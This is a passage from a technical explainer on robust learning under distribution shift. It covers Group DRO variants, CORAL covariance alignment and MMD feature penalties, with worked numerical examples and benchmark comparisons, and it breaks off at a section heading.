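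*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) proposes minimising the largest regret across groups, where a group's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss achievable on that group. If B's lowest achievable loss is 0.05, the first model's largest regret is 0.35 and the second's is 0.03, so the second model is better by this measure. In the paper's own example, with one clean and one noisy distribution, the worst regret is 0.21 for ordinary distributionally robust optimisation and 0.03 for the new objective. However, the method requires an estimate of each group's lowest achievable loss, which is least reliable for small groups. The paper also gives a case in which the ordinary objective arguably strikes the better balance.

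Random labelling errors can be just as damaging when they affect all groups. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% with clean labels to 52.2% with 30% label noise, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two kinds of bird. Mislabelled examples have high losses for a model that has learned the right pattern, so the losses no longer show on which group the model performs worst.

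Label noise also increases the number of examples needed to learn from many groups at once. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) studies $k$ groups that share the same best classifier. With clean labels, the number of examples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $(d+k)/\varepsilon$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the class of models. With a constant rate of label noise, the extra groups add about $k/\varepsilon^2$ examples, unless learning each group separately takes fewer. This is because the learner has to check its classifier on every group. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even the best classifier appears to make 25% errors, and telling 25% from 26% takes on the order of 10,000 examples per group. With clean labels, telling 0% from 1% takes on the order of 100. The result applies to any learning method,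 including any version of Group DRO.

Better algorithms can, however, stop one noisy group from getting nearly all the weight. Zhang and colleagues minimise the average loss of the $k$ worst groups instead of the single worst. This amounts to capping each group's weight at $1/k$, so with $k=2$ the hospital whose weight reached 0.90 after ten updates could never go above 0.50. *STaR-DRO* (2026) smooths the losses over time, then gives a group extra emphasis based only on how far its weight exceeds an equal share, up to a limit. Groups that are no harder than average keep their normal influence on the model, whereas in the original algorithm their weights can shrink almost to zero.

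Cao and Li (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, allow for a penalty on uneven weights. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q\in\Delta_m}\ \Big\{\sum_d q_dR_d(\theta)-\nu\,D(q,\text{uniform})\Big\}$$

where $D$ measures how far the weights are from equal. Setting $\nu=0$ gives Group DRO, and a very large $\nu$ gives equal weights, so the developer can choose anything in between. They prove that their algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best solution even with arbitrary label errors and a non-convex loss. The proof covers a model with a single neuron, which is still a long way from a ResNet50.

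## How does CORAL align covariances across domains?

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares domains by the covariances between their features. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is positive when they tend to rise and fall together. A covariance matrix lists the covariances of all pairs of features, with each feature's variance on the diagonal. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2016) gives the example of Westerns, in which most people wear hats. A feature that detects heads may therefore be correlated with one that detects hats in Westerns but not in other films.

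### Whitening and recolouring

The first version of CORAL was a linear transformation for unsupervised domain adaptation. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, start with one labelled domain, the source, and one unlabelled domain, the target. They scale every feature to mean zero and variance one in each domain, but the correlations can still differ. Suppose two features have a correlation of +0.8 at the source hospital and −0.8 at the target hospital:

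$$C_S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_T=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The difference between the two features has a variance of 0.4 at the source hospital and 3.6 at the target. If a linear classifier relies on that difference, its scores vary far more at the target than in training.

Sun and colleagues look for the matrix $A$ that brings the source covariance closest to the target covariance:

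$$\min_A\ \lVert A^\top C_S A-C_T\rVert_F^2$$

The squared Frobenius norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$, is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. When both covariance matrices have full rank, one solution is $A=C_S^{-1/2}C_T^{1/2}$. The first factor "whitens" the source features, removing their correlations and giving them equal variance. The second "recolours" them, giving them the target's covariance. In the example, $A$ moves a source point at $(1,1)$ to $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ and one at $(1,-1)$ to $(3,-3)$, and the source features then have a correlation of −0.8. The classifier trains on the transformed source features with their original labels, and developers apply it to the target features without transforming them.

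With thousands of features, a covariance matrix rarely has full rank, so whitening it would mean dividing by zero. Sun and colleagues therefore add the identity matrix to both covariance matrices first. This weakens the correction when variances are small. In the two-feature example, the source correlation would fall only to about +0.25. The added term matters less for the main directions of variation in real features, since the largest singular value of one of their covariance matrices was 354. Accuracy hardly changed on the tasks where they varied the size of the added term from 0 to 1.

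Sun and colleagues argue that whitening both domains, which might seem simpler, fails on real data because source and target features tend to vary along different directions, and whitening doesn't align those directions. Whitening both domains would work in two dimensions.

CORAL takes very little computation. For 795 source and 2,817 target images with 4,096 features each, the transformation took less than a minute on a laptop. On images of ten kinds of object photographed in four settings, CORAL raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 46.7% with hand-designed image features. The gain on product reviews was smaller, from 76.7% to 78.0%.

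### The Deep CORAL loss

Linear CORAL doesn't change the network that produces the features. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turned the same idea into a differentiable loss, so that it can shape the features during training:

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert_F^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $C_S$ and $C_T$ are now covariance matrices estimated from the current batch. If the batch has $n_S$ source examples with feature vectors $x_i$ and mean $\bar x$, then

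$$C_S=\frac{1}{n_S-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S}(x_i-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)^\top$$

and $C_T$ has the same form. For the two hospitals, $C_S-C_T$ has zeros on the diagonal and 1.6 in the other two places. The squares add up to $2\times1.6^2=5.12$, and dividing by $4\times2^2=16$ gives a loss of 0.32. The means and variances agree, so comparing the features one at a time would reveal no difference between the hospitals.

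The gradient with respect to one source example's features is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{CORAL}}}{\partial x_i}=\frac{1}{d^2(n_S-1)}\,(C_S-C_T)(x_i-\bar x)$$

and gradient descent moves the features in the opposite direction. For a source patch at $(1,1)$ relative to the mean, the matrix product is $(1.6,1.6)$, so the step pulls the patch towards the mean. For one at $(1,-1)$ the product is $(-1.6,1.6)$, and the step pushes it further out. Target patches move the other way. If the points could move freely, the two elongated clouds would both become round.

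The two hospitals' features can't be adjusted independently, because the same network computes both. Suppose the network's next layer is linear and takes only these two features as inputs. Its outputs can have equal covariances at both hospitals only if it ignores one of the inputs. An output that mixed the two would have a different variance at each hospital, and two outputs that used one input each would have covariances of opposite sign. Dropping a feature is harmless if the other is enough to recognise a tumour, but it reduces accuracy if the diagnosis depends on both. Linear CORAL avoids this problem by transforming only the source features. Sun and colleagues describe shared transformations as finding a space that ignores the differences between domains, and one-sided transformations as bridging them.

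### Why the penalty needs the prediction loss

The CORAL loss alone has a useless solution. If the network maps every input to the same point, both covariance matrices are zero and so is the loss, but the features contain no information about the label. Sun and Saenko therefore minimise

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{CORAL}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss on labelled source examples and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. After a collapse, the classifier would have to make the same prediction for every patch. On data where half the patches contain tumour, its average cross-entropy loss could not fall below $\log 2\approx0.69$, so training has a strong reason to keep the features apart.

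However, the prediction loss doesn't stop the features from shrinking. Halving every feature divides the covariances by 4 and the CORAL loss by 16, from 0.32 to 0.02 in the example. A linear classifier can then double its weights and make the same predictions. A low CORAL loss is therefore weak evidence that two domains have become more alike, unless the scale of the features is unchanged.

Sun and Saenko applied their penalty to the network's final outputs, so if the penalty shrinks those outputs, no later layer can scale them back up. They report that the CORAL distance between domains became at least 100 times larger without the penalty than with it. But outputs only 3.2 times larger would produce that ratio, so it doesn't show how much the correlations differed.

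The main test of Deep CORAL used Office, a dataset of 31 categories of office objects in three domains: Amazon pictures, webcam images and photographs from a digital SLR camera. Over all six pairs of source and target, Deep CORAL averaged 72.1%, compared with 70.1% for the same network without adaptation and 70.4% for linear CORAL. Models trained on Amazon pictures gained the most over the unadapted network, 4.8 points on webcam images and 3.0 on SLR photographs. Between the webcam and the SLR camera, where accuracy was already above 95%, the gains were 0.3 points or less. Deep CORAL's average was competitive in 2016 and slightly higher than those of two methods based on MMD.

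### From one target to many training domains

In domain generalisation there is no target data to align with, so the penalty compares the training domains with one another. With $m$ domains, feature means $\mu_i$ and covariance matrices $C_i$, a typical objective is

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m R_i+\lambda\,\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2+\lVert C_i-C_j\rVert_F^2\Big)$$

where $R_i$ is the prediction loss in domain $i$. All the domains now have labels, and all contribute to the prediction loss. The method relies on features that match across the known hospitals also matching at a new one, which the objective has no way to check.

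CORAL needs the term for the means because a constant shift doesn't change the covariances. If one hospital's stain added 1 to a feature on every slide, the covariance matrix would stay the same, but the squared difference in means would be 1. The original linear method didn't need this term because it had already set the means to zero. Adding the term also brings CORAL closer to MMD with a quadratic kernel, which is a special case of the more general distance explained in the next section.

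Published versions of CORAL differ in which statistics they match and how they scale the penalty. *Simple Domain Generalization Methods are Strong Baselines for Open Domain Generalization* (2023) averages the covariance differences over all pairs of domains and does not match the means. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz match both means and covariances in DomainBed, their software for comparing domain generalisation methods. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), a study of predicting adverse events in intensive care, uses the DomainBed version and describes it as leaving out the factor $1/(4d^2)$. For a ResNet50 with $d = 2{,}048$ features, $4d^2$ is about 17 million. The same penalty weight can therefore have very different effects, depending on whether the code sums the squared differences or averages them.

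### Many domains and small batches

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of domains. The wildlife-camera data in WILDS has 243 training cameras and thus 29,403 pairs. The comparisons themselves need not be that expensive, because the sum over all pairs equals $m$ times the sum of each matrix's squared distance from the average matrix:

$$\sum_{i<j}\lVert C_i-C_j\rVert_F^2=m\sum_{i=1}^m\lVert C_i-\bar C\rVert_F^2$$

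Memory is a more serious limit. Eight images from every camera would make a batch of 1,944. Koh and colleagues instead draw a few domains for each batch, with eight examples from each by default. A batch of 32 then covers four cameras, which form six pairs. Some cameras also have very little data. The median across the whole dataset is 194 images per camera, but at least one camera has only one image, which is too few to estimate a covariance.

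This sampling also gives every domain equal weight in the prediction loss, however little data it has. Differences between CORAL and ERM results can therefore come from the reweighting as well as the penalty. On the toxic-comment data, Koh and colleagues attribute CORAL's improvement over ERM to the extra sampling of minority groups.

A covariance matrix estimated from eight examples is very noisy. With 2,048 features, the matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, but eight examples can vary around their mean in at most seven directions. Two batches from the same hospital will usually vary in different directions, so the CORAL penalty is positive even though the underlying distributions are identical. Covariance was easier to estimate in Sun and Saenko's experiments on the Office dataset, which used batches of 128 and 31 outputs, giving a matrix with 496 distinct entries.

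For normally distributed features, it is possible to calculate the size of this error. Let $\hat C_A$ and $\hat C_B$ be estimates from independent batches of $n$ examples from domains $A$ and $B$, and let $\operatorname{tr}$ stand for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat C_A-\hat C_B\rVert_F^2=\lVert C_A-C_B\rVert_F^2+\frac{t(C_A)+t(C_B)}{n-1},\qquad t(C)=(\operatorname{tr}C)^2+\operatorname{tr}(C^2)$$

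Suppose both batches come from the source hospital in the earlier example, where the correlation is +0.8. The true CORAL loss is zero, but the loss computed from the batches averages 0.13 with eight examples per batch, 0.03 with 32 and 0.007 with 128. For comparison, reversing the correlation to −0.8 gave a loss of 0.32.

The error from small batches is positive on average, so it doesn't cancel out over many batches. It shrinks when the features shrink, so it adds to the pressure towards collapse, even when the domains already match.

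### CORAL with unlabelled target data

CORAL was designed for adaptation, so its poor results in domain generalisation might reflect the lack of target data. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) made this testable by adding 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight WILDS datasets. They ran CORAL on six of these, penalising differences in both means and covariances, and compared it with ERM trained only on the labelled data. On image tasks, both methods used strong data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images.

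| Task and measure | Source of unlabelled data | ERM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras, macro F1 | Other cameras | 32.2 (1.2) | 27.9 (0.4) |
| Tumour detection, accuracy (%) | Test hospital | 82.0 (7.4) | 77.9 (6.6) |
| Land use, worst-region accuracy (%) | Test period | 34.8 (1.5) | 34.1 (0.6) |
| Wealth from satellite images, correlation | Test countries | 0.49 (0.06) | 0.36 (0.08) |
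| Molecular activity, average precision | Test molecule families | 28.3 (0.1) | 26.6 (0.2) |
| Product reviews, 10th-percentile accuracy (%) | Test reviewers | 54.2 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations between repeated runs. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each species and averages the results over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. CORAL's mean score was lower on all six tasks. The gaps for tumour detection and land use are within the variation between runs, but the gaps for wildlife cameras, wealth and molecules are clearly larger.

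On two of these tasks, the penalty also harmed performance in the training domains. Macro F1 on the training cameras fell from 47.0 to 40.5, and the correlation for wealth in the training countries fell from 0.66 to 0.54. One would expect such drops if alignment removed useful information, whereas poor transfer to new domains would not explain them.

Noisy covariance estimates from small batches may explain part of this. Sagawa and colleagues tried batches with 3, 7 or 15 unlabelled examples for each labelled one. The wildlife-camera batches had 24 images, so even the lowest ratio left only six labelled images for estimating a covariance matrix. But CORAL also lost 1.7 points on the molecule data, where batches had 4,096 examples.

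The implementation also treated all the labelled data as one domain and all the unlabelled data as another, although each included many cameras or countries. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that methods which use these finer divisions could do better. They also point out that newer alignment methods can outperform CORAL.

For tumour detection, the unlabelled slides clearly contained useful information, since SwAV, which first trains the network to group similar images without labels, reached 91.4% with the same data. Data augmentation raised ERM from 70.8% to 82.0% without any unlabelled data, probably because its random colour changes resemble differences in staining. CORAL may have little left to correct when developers can imitate a shift in this way.

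To check their code, Sagawa and colleagues also trained models on photographs and tested them on sketches from DomainNet, a standard adaptation benchmark. They tuned every method with labelled sketches, which would not be available in a real deployment. CORAL scored 33.6% and ERM scored 35.9%, while all the other adaptation methods beat ERM when they used the same strong augmentation. Sagawa and colleagues found no comparable earlier result for CORAL on this pair of domains, so a fault in their implementation is hard to rule out completely. Still, these seven comparisons are much stronger evidence than the two-point gain on Office in 2016.

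Later work has tried to limit how much the penalty harms prediction. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) keeps the CORAL penalty but changes how training balances it against the prediction loss. This raised average accuracy on DomainBed's image datasets from 67.5% to 68.2%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the usual weighted sum of loss and penalty is part of CORAL's problem. The experiment used no unlabelled data from the test domains, so it doesn't show whether the same change would help with adaptation.

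## How does MMD compare whole feature distributions?

CORAL compares the means and covariances of two domains' features, but domains can match on both and still have different feature distributions. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between distributions that, with a suitable kernel, can reflect any difference between them. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) used it in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. In one of their examples, which resembles the hospital problem, biologists have measurements of the same tissue from different laboratories and want to know whether they can pool the data or whether differences in procedure have changed the measurements. MMD training uses the same distance as a penalty on a network's features.

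### Kernels and mean embeddings

A kernel, $k(a,b)$, is a function that gives a similarity score for two inputs. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(a,b)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The score is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between inputs grows. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Inputs one bandwidth apart score 0.61, and inputs three bandwidths apart score 0.01.

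For every valid kernel there is a map $\phi$ that turns each input into a longer, possibly infinite, vector, so that the kernel is an inner product: $k(a,b)=\langle\phi(a),\phi(b)\rangle$. The mean embedding of a distribution $P$ is the average of these vectors, and MMD is the distance between two mean embeddings:

$$\bar\phi_P=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\phi(x)],\qquad \mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\lVert\bar\phi_P-\bar\phi_Q\rVert$$

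This average can hold far more information than an ordinary mean. For example, if $\phi(x)$ contains $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$, two distributions have the same embedding only if all three averages are equal.

The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition. Each kernel defines a class of functions, and Gretton and colleagues look for the function of size at most one in this class whose average differs most between $P$ and $Q$. They prove that this largest difference equals the distance between the embeddings. At any point $t$, the value of this function is proportional to $t$'s average similarity to inputs from $P$ minus its average similarity to inputs from $Q$, so it is high where $P$ has more data nearby and low where $Q$ has more.

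Nobody has to compute $\phi$. Expanding the squared distance leaves only averages of the kernel:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The first two terms measure how similar patches from the same hospital are, and the third measures how similar patches from different hospitals are. If the hospitals have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the total is zero.

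With some kernels, two different distributions can have an MMD of zero. For example, with $k(a,b)=a\cdot b$, the map is $\phi(x)=x$, so MMD is only the distance between the means. An MMD of zero guarantees that the distributions are equal only when the kernel is characteristic, which means that different distributions always have different mean embeddings. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic for every bandwidth, and so is the Laplace kernel, which decays exponentially with distance instead of squared distance. Even with a characteristic kernel, the MMD of two different distributions is above zero but can be far too small to measure or to influence training.

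### Estimating MMD from two small samples

In practice the averages come from samples. With $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from one domain and $y_1,\dots,y_r$ from another, the simplest estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{r^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{nr}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

For example, a single feature might have values $\{0,1\}$ at one hospital and $\{2,3\}$ at the other, with $\sigma=1$. Within each hospital, two of the four comparisons pair a value with itself and score 1, and the other two score $e^{-0.5}\approx0.607$, so the average is 0.803. Between the hospitals, the distances are 2, 3, 1 and 2, and the average score is 0.222. The squared MMD is therefore $0.803+0.803-2\times0.222\approx1.16$.

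This estimate is biased upwards because it compares each value with itself. Gretton and colleagues also give an unbiased estimate, which leaves out those comparisons and divides by $n(n-1)$ and $r(r-1)$ instead of $n^2$ and $r^2$. In the example it is 0.77. It can be negative for some samples, even though it estimates a squared distance, but its average over samples is still correct. *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests* (2025) compares the two estimates using a kernel for sequences and finds that the biased one performs better in testing in some cases.

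With small batches, the bias can be larger than the differences of interest. If both batches come from the same distribution, the true MMD is zero, but the biased estimate averages $(1/n+1/r)(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the average similarity of two independent draws. For a standard normal feature and $\sigma=1$, that is about 0.11 with eight examples per domain and 0.03 with 32. A network can reduce this error by making the features within each domain more similar, so the biased estimate adds some pressure towards shrinking the features, as noisy covariance estimates do in CORAL.

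### Choosing the bandwidth

The same four values give very different results at other bandwidths. The last column of the table shows how strongly the biased estimate pulls the value 1 towards the other hospital's values, measured by the size of the gradient.

| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | Average similarity within each hospital | Average similarity between hospitals | Squared MMD | Pull on the value 1 |
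|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 1.00 | about $2\times10^{-20}$ |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.222 | 1.16 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

At $\sigma=0.1$, every value is similar only to itself. The squared MMD of 1.00 comes entirely from comparing values with themselves, and the unbiased estimate is practically zero. Moving a value slightly barely changes any of the scores, so the penalty is large but has no gradient to train on. A network with this penalty would train almost exactly as it would with ERM.

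At $\sigma=10$, all the values look nearly identical. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) shows that the squared MMD with a wide Gaussian kernel is approximately

$$\frac{\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ are the ordinary means. In the example, the means are 0.5 and 2.5, and the formula gives $2^2/10^2=0.04$. The kernel is still characteristic, but a penalty based on it does little more than match means.

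The median rule sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between pairs of examples. The six distances among the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 have a median of 1.5, which gives a squared MMD of 0.92. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) tried a range of bandwidths on three datasets. The median rule's bandwidths were close to those that best separated the distributions, while much smaller or larger ones did poorly. One dataset was a 100-dimensional normal distribution with the first coordinate shifted by one, a change in the mean that even an overly wide kernel can detect.

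The median rule does less well when the means agree. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* tested it on features from three audio models, using a shift of the mean and a rotation of matching size. With the median rule, the test detected the mean shift in all 20 draws for every model, but detected the rotation in only 1, 4 and 0 of the 20 draws, respectively. Smaller bandwidths can work much better: with one model's features, the test detected a distortion in all 20 draws using bandwidths based on 2–10% of the median squared distance, but in only one draw using the median rule. The median rule is a reasonable starting point, but it can make MMD much less sensitive to differences beyond the mean, which are the reason to use MMD instead of matching means.

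A common remedy is to add kernels with several bandwidths. The squared MMD of a sum of kernels is the sum of their squared MMDs, so the penalty has a useful gradient as long as one bandwidth suits the data. With bandwidths of 0.1, 1 and 10, the pull on the value 1 is $0+0.74+0.02=0.76$. If the second hospital's values were 20 and 21, the kernel with $\sigma=1$ would exert almost no pull between the hospitals, but the kernel with $\sigma=10$ would still exert some.

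*Generative Moment Matching Networks* (2015) trains networks to generate images by minimising the MMD between real and generated data. It uses a sum of kernels with different bandwidths, choosing simple values such as 1, 5 and 10. It also takes the square root of the squared MMD, because the squared version has little gradient near zero. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Generalization* (2021) also uses a mixture of bandwidths, citing earlier findings that five or more work well.

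If the bandwidth is fixed, a network can reduce the MMD simply by shrinking its features. The Gaussian kernel depends only on distance divided by $\sigma$, so dividing every feature by ten has the same effect as multiplying the bandwidth by ten. In the example, this reduces the squared MMD from 1.16 to 0.04, and the next layer can undo the change by multiplying its weights by ten. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) sets $\sigma^2$ to the mean squared distance in the data and uses five kernels with bandwidths from $\sigma/8$ to $2\sigma$, so the bandwidths shrink with the features and rescaling no longer reduces the MMD. Every score would still be equal if all the features collapsed to one point, so MMD needs the prediction loss as much as CORAL does.

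### How MMD relates to CORAL

With a degree-two polynomial kernel, MMD becomes almost the same as CORAL. Take $k(a,b)=(1+a\cdot b)^2$. Multiplying out the square gives $1+2\,a\cdot b+(a\cdot b)^2$, so $\phi(x)$ contains a constant, every feature and every product of two features. The squared MMD is then

$$2\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2+\lVert M_P-M_Q\rVert_F^2,\qquad M_P=C_P+\mu_P\mu_P^\top$$

where $M_P$ holds the average products of pairs of features, or second moments, and $C_P$ is the covariance matrix. The difference from CORAL is that CORAL subtracts the means before multiplying. If the means agree, the two penalties are the same up to a constant. For the two hospitals with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8, the quadratic kernel gives a squared MMD of 5.12, which is the CORAL loss of 0.32 before the division by $4d^2=16$. If the means differ, the values can differ as well, but both penalties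 are zero under the same condition, provided that CORAL includes its term for the means.

Neither can detect differences in the shape of a distribution beyond its mean and covariance. Suppose a feature is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability at one hospital and follows a standard normal distribution at the other. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the CORAL loss is zero. With a Gaussian kernel and $\sigma=1$, the three averages are

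$$\frac{1+e^{-2}}{2}\approx0.568,\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt3}\approx0.577,\qquad \frac{e^{-1/4}}{\sqrt2}\approx0.551$$

and the squared MMD is $0.568+0.577-2\times0.551\approx0.044$. A classifier could easily be affected by such a difference. One hospital has two clearly separate clusters and the other has most of its data in the gap between them.

This advantage over CORAL depends on the bandwidth. At $\sigma=10$ the squared MMD in this example falls to about 0.000000007. The reason is that a wide Gaussian kernel gives each higher moment much less weight than the one before. When the means agree, its leading term is

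$$\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\left(\tfrac12\lVert C_P-C_Q\rVert_F^2+\tfrac14\big(\operatorname{tr}(C_P-C_Q)\big)^2\right)$$

so a wide kernel behaves like a version of CORAL that puts most of its weight on the means, some on the covariances and almost none on anything else.

Even at $\sigma=1$, the value of 0.044 is less than half the average error of the biased estimate with eight examples per domain. In theory, MMD can distinguish more distributions than CORAL, but a small batch may not contain enough data to benefit from this.

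### From adaptation to new domains

Kernel methods for domain generalisation are older than the deep-learning versions. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) introduced Domain Invariant Component Analysis, which learns a transformation of the data that makes the domains' input distributions as similar as possible while preserving the relation between inputs and labels. The method uses a fixed kernel and doesn't train a network to produce the features.

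MMD was first used in deep networks for unsupervised domain adaptation. *Deep Domain Confusion* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2014) added a narrow layer to an image classifier and penalised the distance between the average source features and the average target features in that layer. This is MMD with the kernel $k(a,b)=a\cdot b$, so it matches only the means. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2015) applied an MMD penalty with several Gaussian kernels to several later layers. Deep CORAL narrowly outperformed both methods on Office.

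For domain generalisation, the objective has the same form as CORAL's, with the squared MMD between each pair of training domains as the penalty. Li, Pan and colleagues (2018) worried that features matched only across the training domains might overfit to those domains. Their method, in *Domain Generalization with Adversarial Feature Learning*, combines MMD with an adversarial autoencoder and has four parts:

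1. An encoder turns each input into a feature vector, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the input from it. The reconstruction loss discourages the encoder from discarding information.
2. An MMD penalty makes the feature distributions of the training domains similar.
3. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the feature vectors from random draws from a fixed Laplace distribution. The encoder learns to make them indistinguishable.
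4. A classifier predicts the label from the feature vector.

The third part gives all domains a common target that doesn't depend on which hospitals supplied the training data. This is meant to make features from a new hospital follow roughly the same distribution, but that can't be checked during training. The method also has more parts to balance, since the reconstruction, MMD and adversarial losses each need a weight.

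### What benchmarks call MMD

Benchmark results labelled "MMD" usually come from a simpler method than the one in Li and colleagues' 2018 paper. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite that paper for MMD in DomainBed, but their version has no decoder, discriminator or Laplace distribution. It is ERM with the MMD penalty added to the prediction loss. A poor score is therefore evidence about the penalty, but only weak evidence about the full autoencoder method.

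DomainBed's MMD penalty uses a mixture of Gaussian kernels, and *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) adopted this mixture. Zhang and Zhang built the experiments in *Towards Principled Disentanglement* on a modified copy of DomainBed. In that copy, the only adjustable setting specific to MMD or CORAL is the penalty weight, which both methods share and which defaults to 1. The automatic search over settings therefore cannot adjust the kernel bandwidths, even though they determine which differences the penalty can reduce.

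A weight of 1 also has a different effect in each method. With a single Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD cannot exceed 2, because every similarity score is between 0 and 1. The CORAL penalty has no upper limit, because it grows with the scale of the features.

The names of the settings can mislead as well. The penalty weight in Zhang and Zhang's code is called `mmd_gamma`, but many descriptions of the Gaussian kernel use $\gamma$ for the bandwidth. *Gram-MMD* (2026), for example, defines

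$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}$$

so a larger $\gamma$ means a narrower kernel. In PyWhy's *dowhy.causal_prediction.algorithms package*, part of a library for causal inference, the documentation instead calls the reciprocal of $\gamma$ the bandwidth. A $\gamma$ of 0.000001 is a bandwidth of one million by that definition, but a $\sigma$ of about 707 by the other. The same package makes the link to CORAL explicit, since one option switches its penalty from a Gaussian kernel to the distance between means and covariances.

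A fixed list of bandwidths can suit the features badly even if it covers a wide range. Suppose a developer sums seven Gaussian kernels with $\gamma$ from 0.001 to 1,000 in powers of ten, and two typical feature vectors have a squared distance of 500. The first kernel gives them a similarity of 0.61, the second gives 0.007, and the other five give practically zero. The sum then behaves much like a single kernel with a bandwidth that nobody chose for these data. The developer can detect this by checking typical distances before training, which takes little computation.

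### The cost of comparing every pair

The estimate compares every example with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the batch size. Two domains with 32 examples each have 2,016 distinct pairs, and doubling both samples raises this to 8,128. For $b$ examples with $d$ features and a sum of $M$ kernels, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* gives the amount of computation as order $b^2(d+M)$. Each extra kernel adds little computation because all the kernels use the same distances.

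This computation is rarely a problem for image networks. With 2,048 features, computing 2,016 distances takes about 4 million multiplications, while a ResNet50 needs around 4 billion to process one full-sized image. Noise from small batches is a more serious limitation, and larger batches need more memory for the network itself. Computation matters more when the featuriser is small or each batch has many domains.

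Gretton and colleagues describe a faster estimate that divides each sample into pairs and uses each example only once. Its computation time grows linearly with the number of examples, and it is unbiased, but it is noisier because it ignores most of the available comparisons. Long and colleagues used this version in their network. With batches of 32, it seems a poor choice because it saves a negligible amount of computation and makes the estimate less precise.

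*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) uses a penalty of the same form for differences between social groups instead of domains, and reduces the computation in two ways. First, it compares each group with the average of all groups instead of comparing every pair. For squared MMD, the two sums differ only by a constant factor, for the same reason as with covariance matrices. Second, it approximates $\phi$ with a limited number of random Fourier features, which are waves of random frequency evaluated at each input. Each domain then needs only one vector of averages, and the computation grows linearly with the number of domains and the number of examples. The approximation adds error, which shrinks as the number of random features grows.

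Other recent work deals with samples of different sizes, which are common when one hospital supplies far more data than another. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) extends the statistical theory to this case. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) derives an exact, unbiased estimate of how much the MMD estimate varies between samples. With a Laplace kernel, computing it takes on the order of $N\log N$ steps for $N$ examples. A developer could use this estimate to judge whether the measured distance between two hospitals is larger than sampling noise, but it doesn't reduce the noise in a training batch.

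*KerJEPA* (2025) gives a linear-time estimator that makes no pairwise comparisons, and a less noisy one for Gaussian kernels. Both require one of the two distributions to be known exactly, such as a standard normal, so they can't directly compare two hospitals, whose feature distributions are both unknown. But they could align every hospital's features with one fixed distribution, which would serve the same purpose as the discriminator in Li and colleagues' method without training a second network.

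## What must be true of the shift for these methods to help?

Whether these methods help depends on how the new hospital differs from the training hospitals. All three can reach their training objective and still fail at the new hospital. CORAL and MMD can align features across hospitals even when the same features call for different diagnoses at different hospitals. Group DRO can produce a model that does well at every training hospital without learning anything useful about the new one.

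### The bound behind alignment

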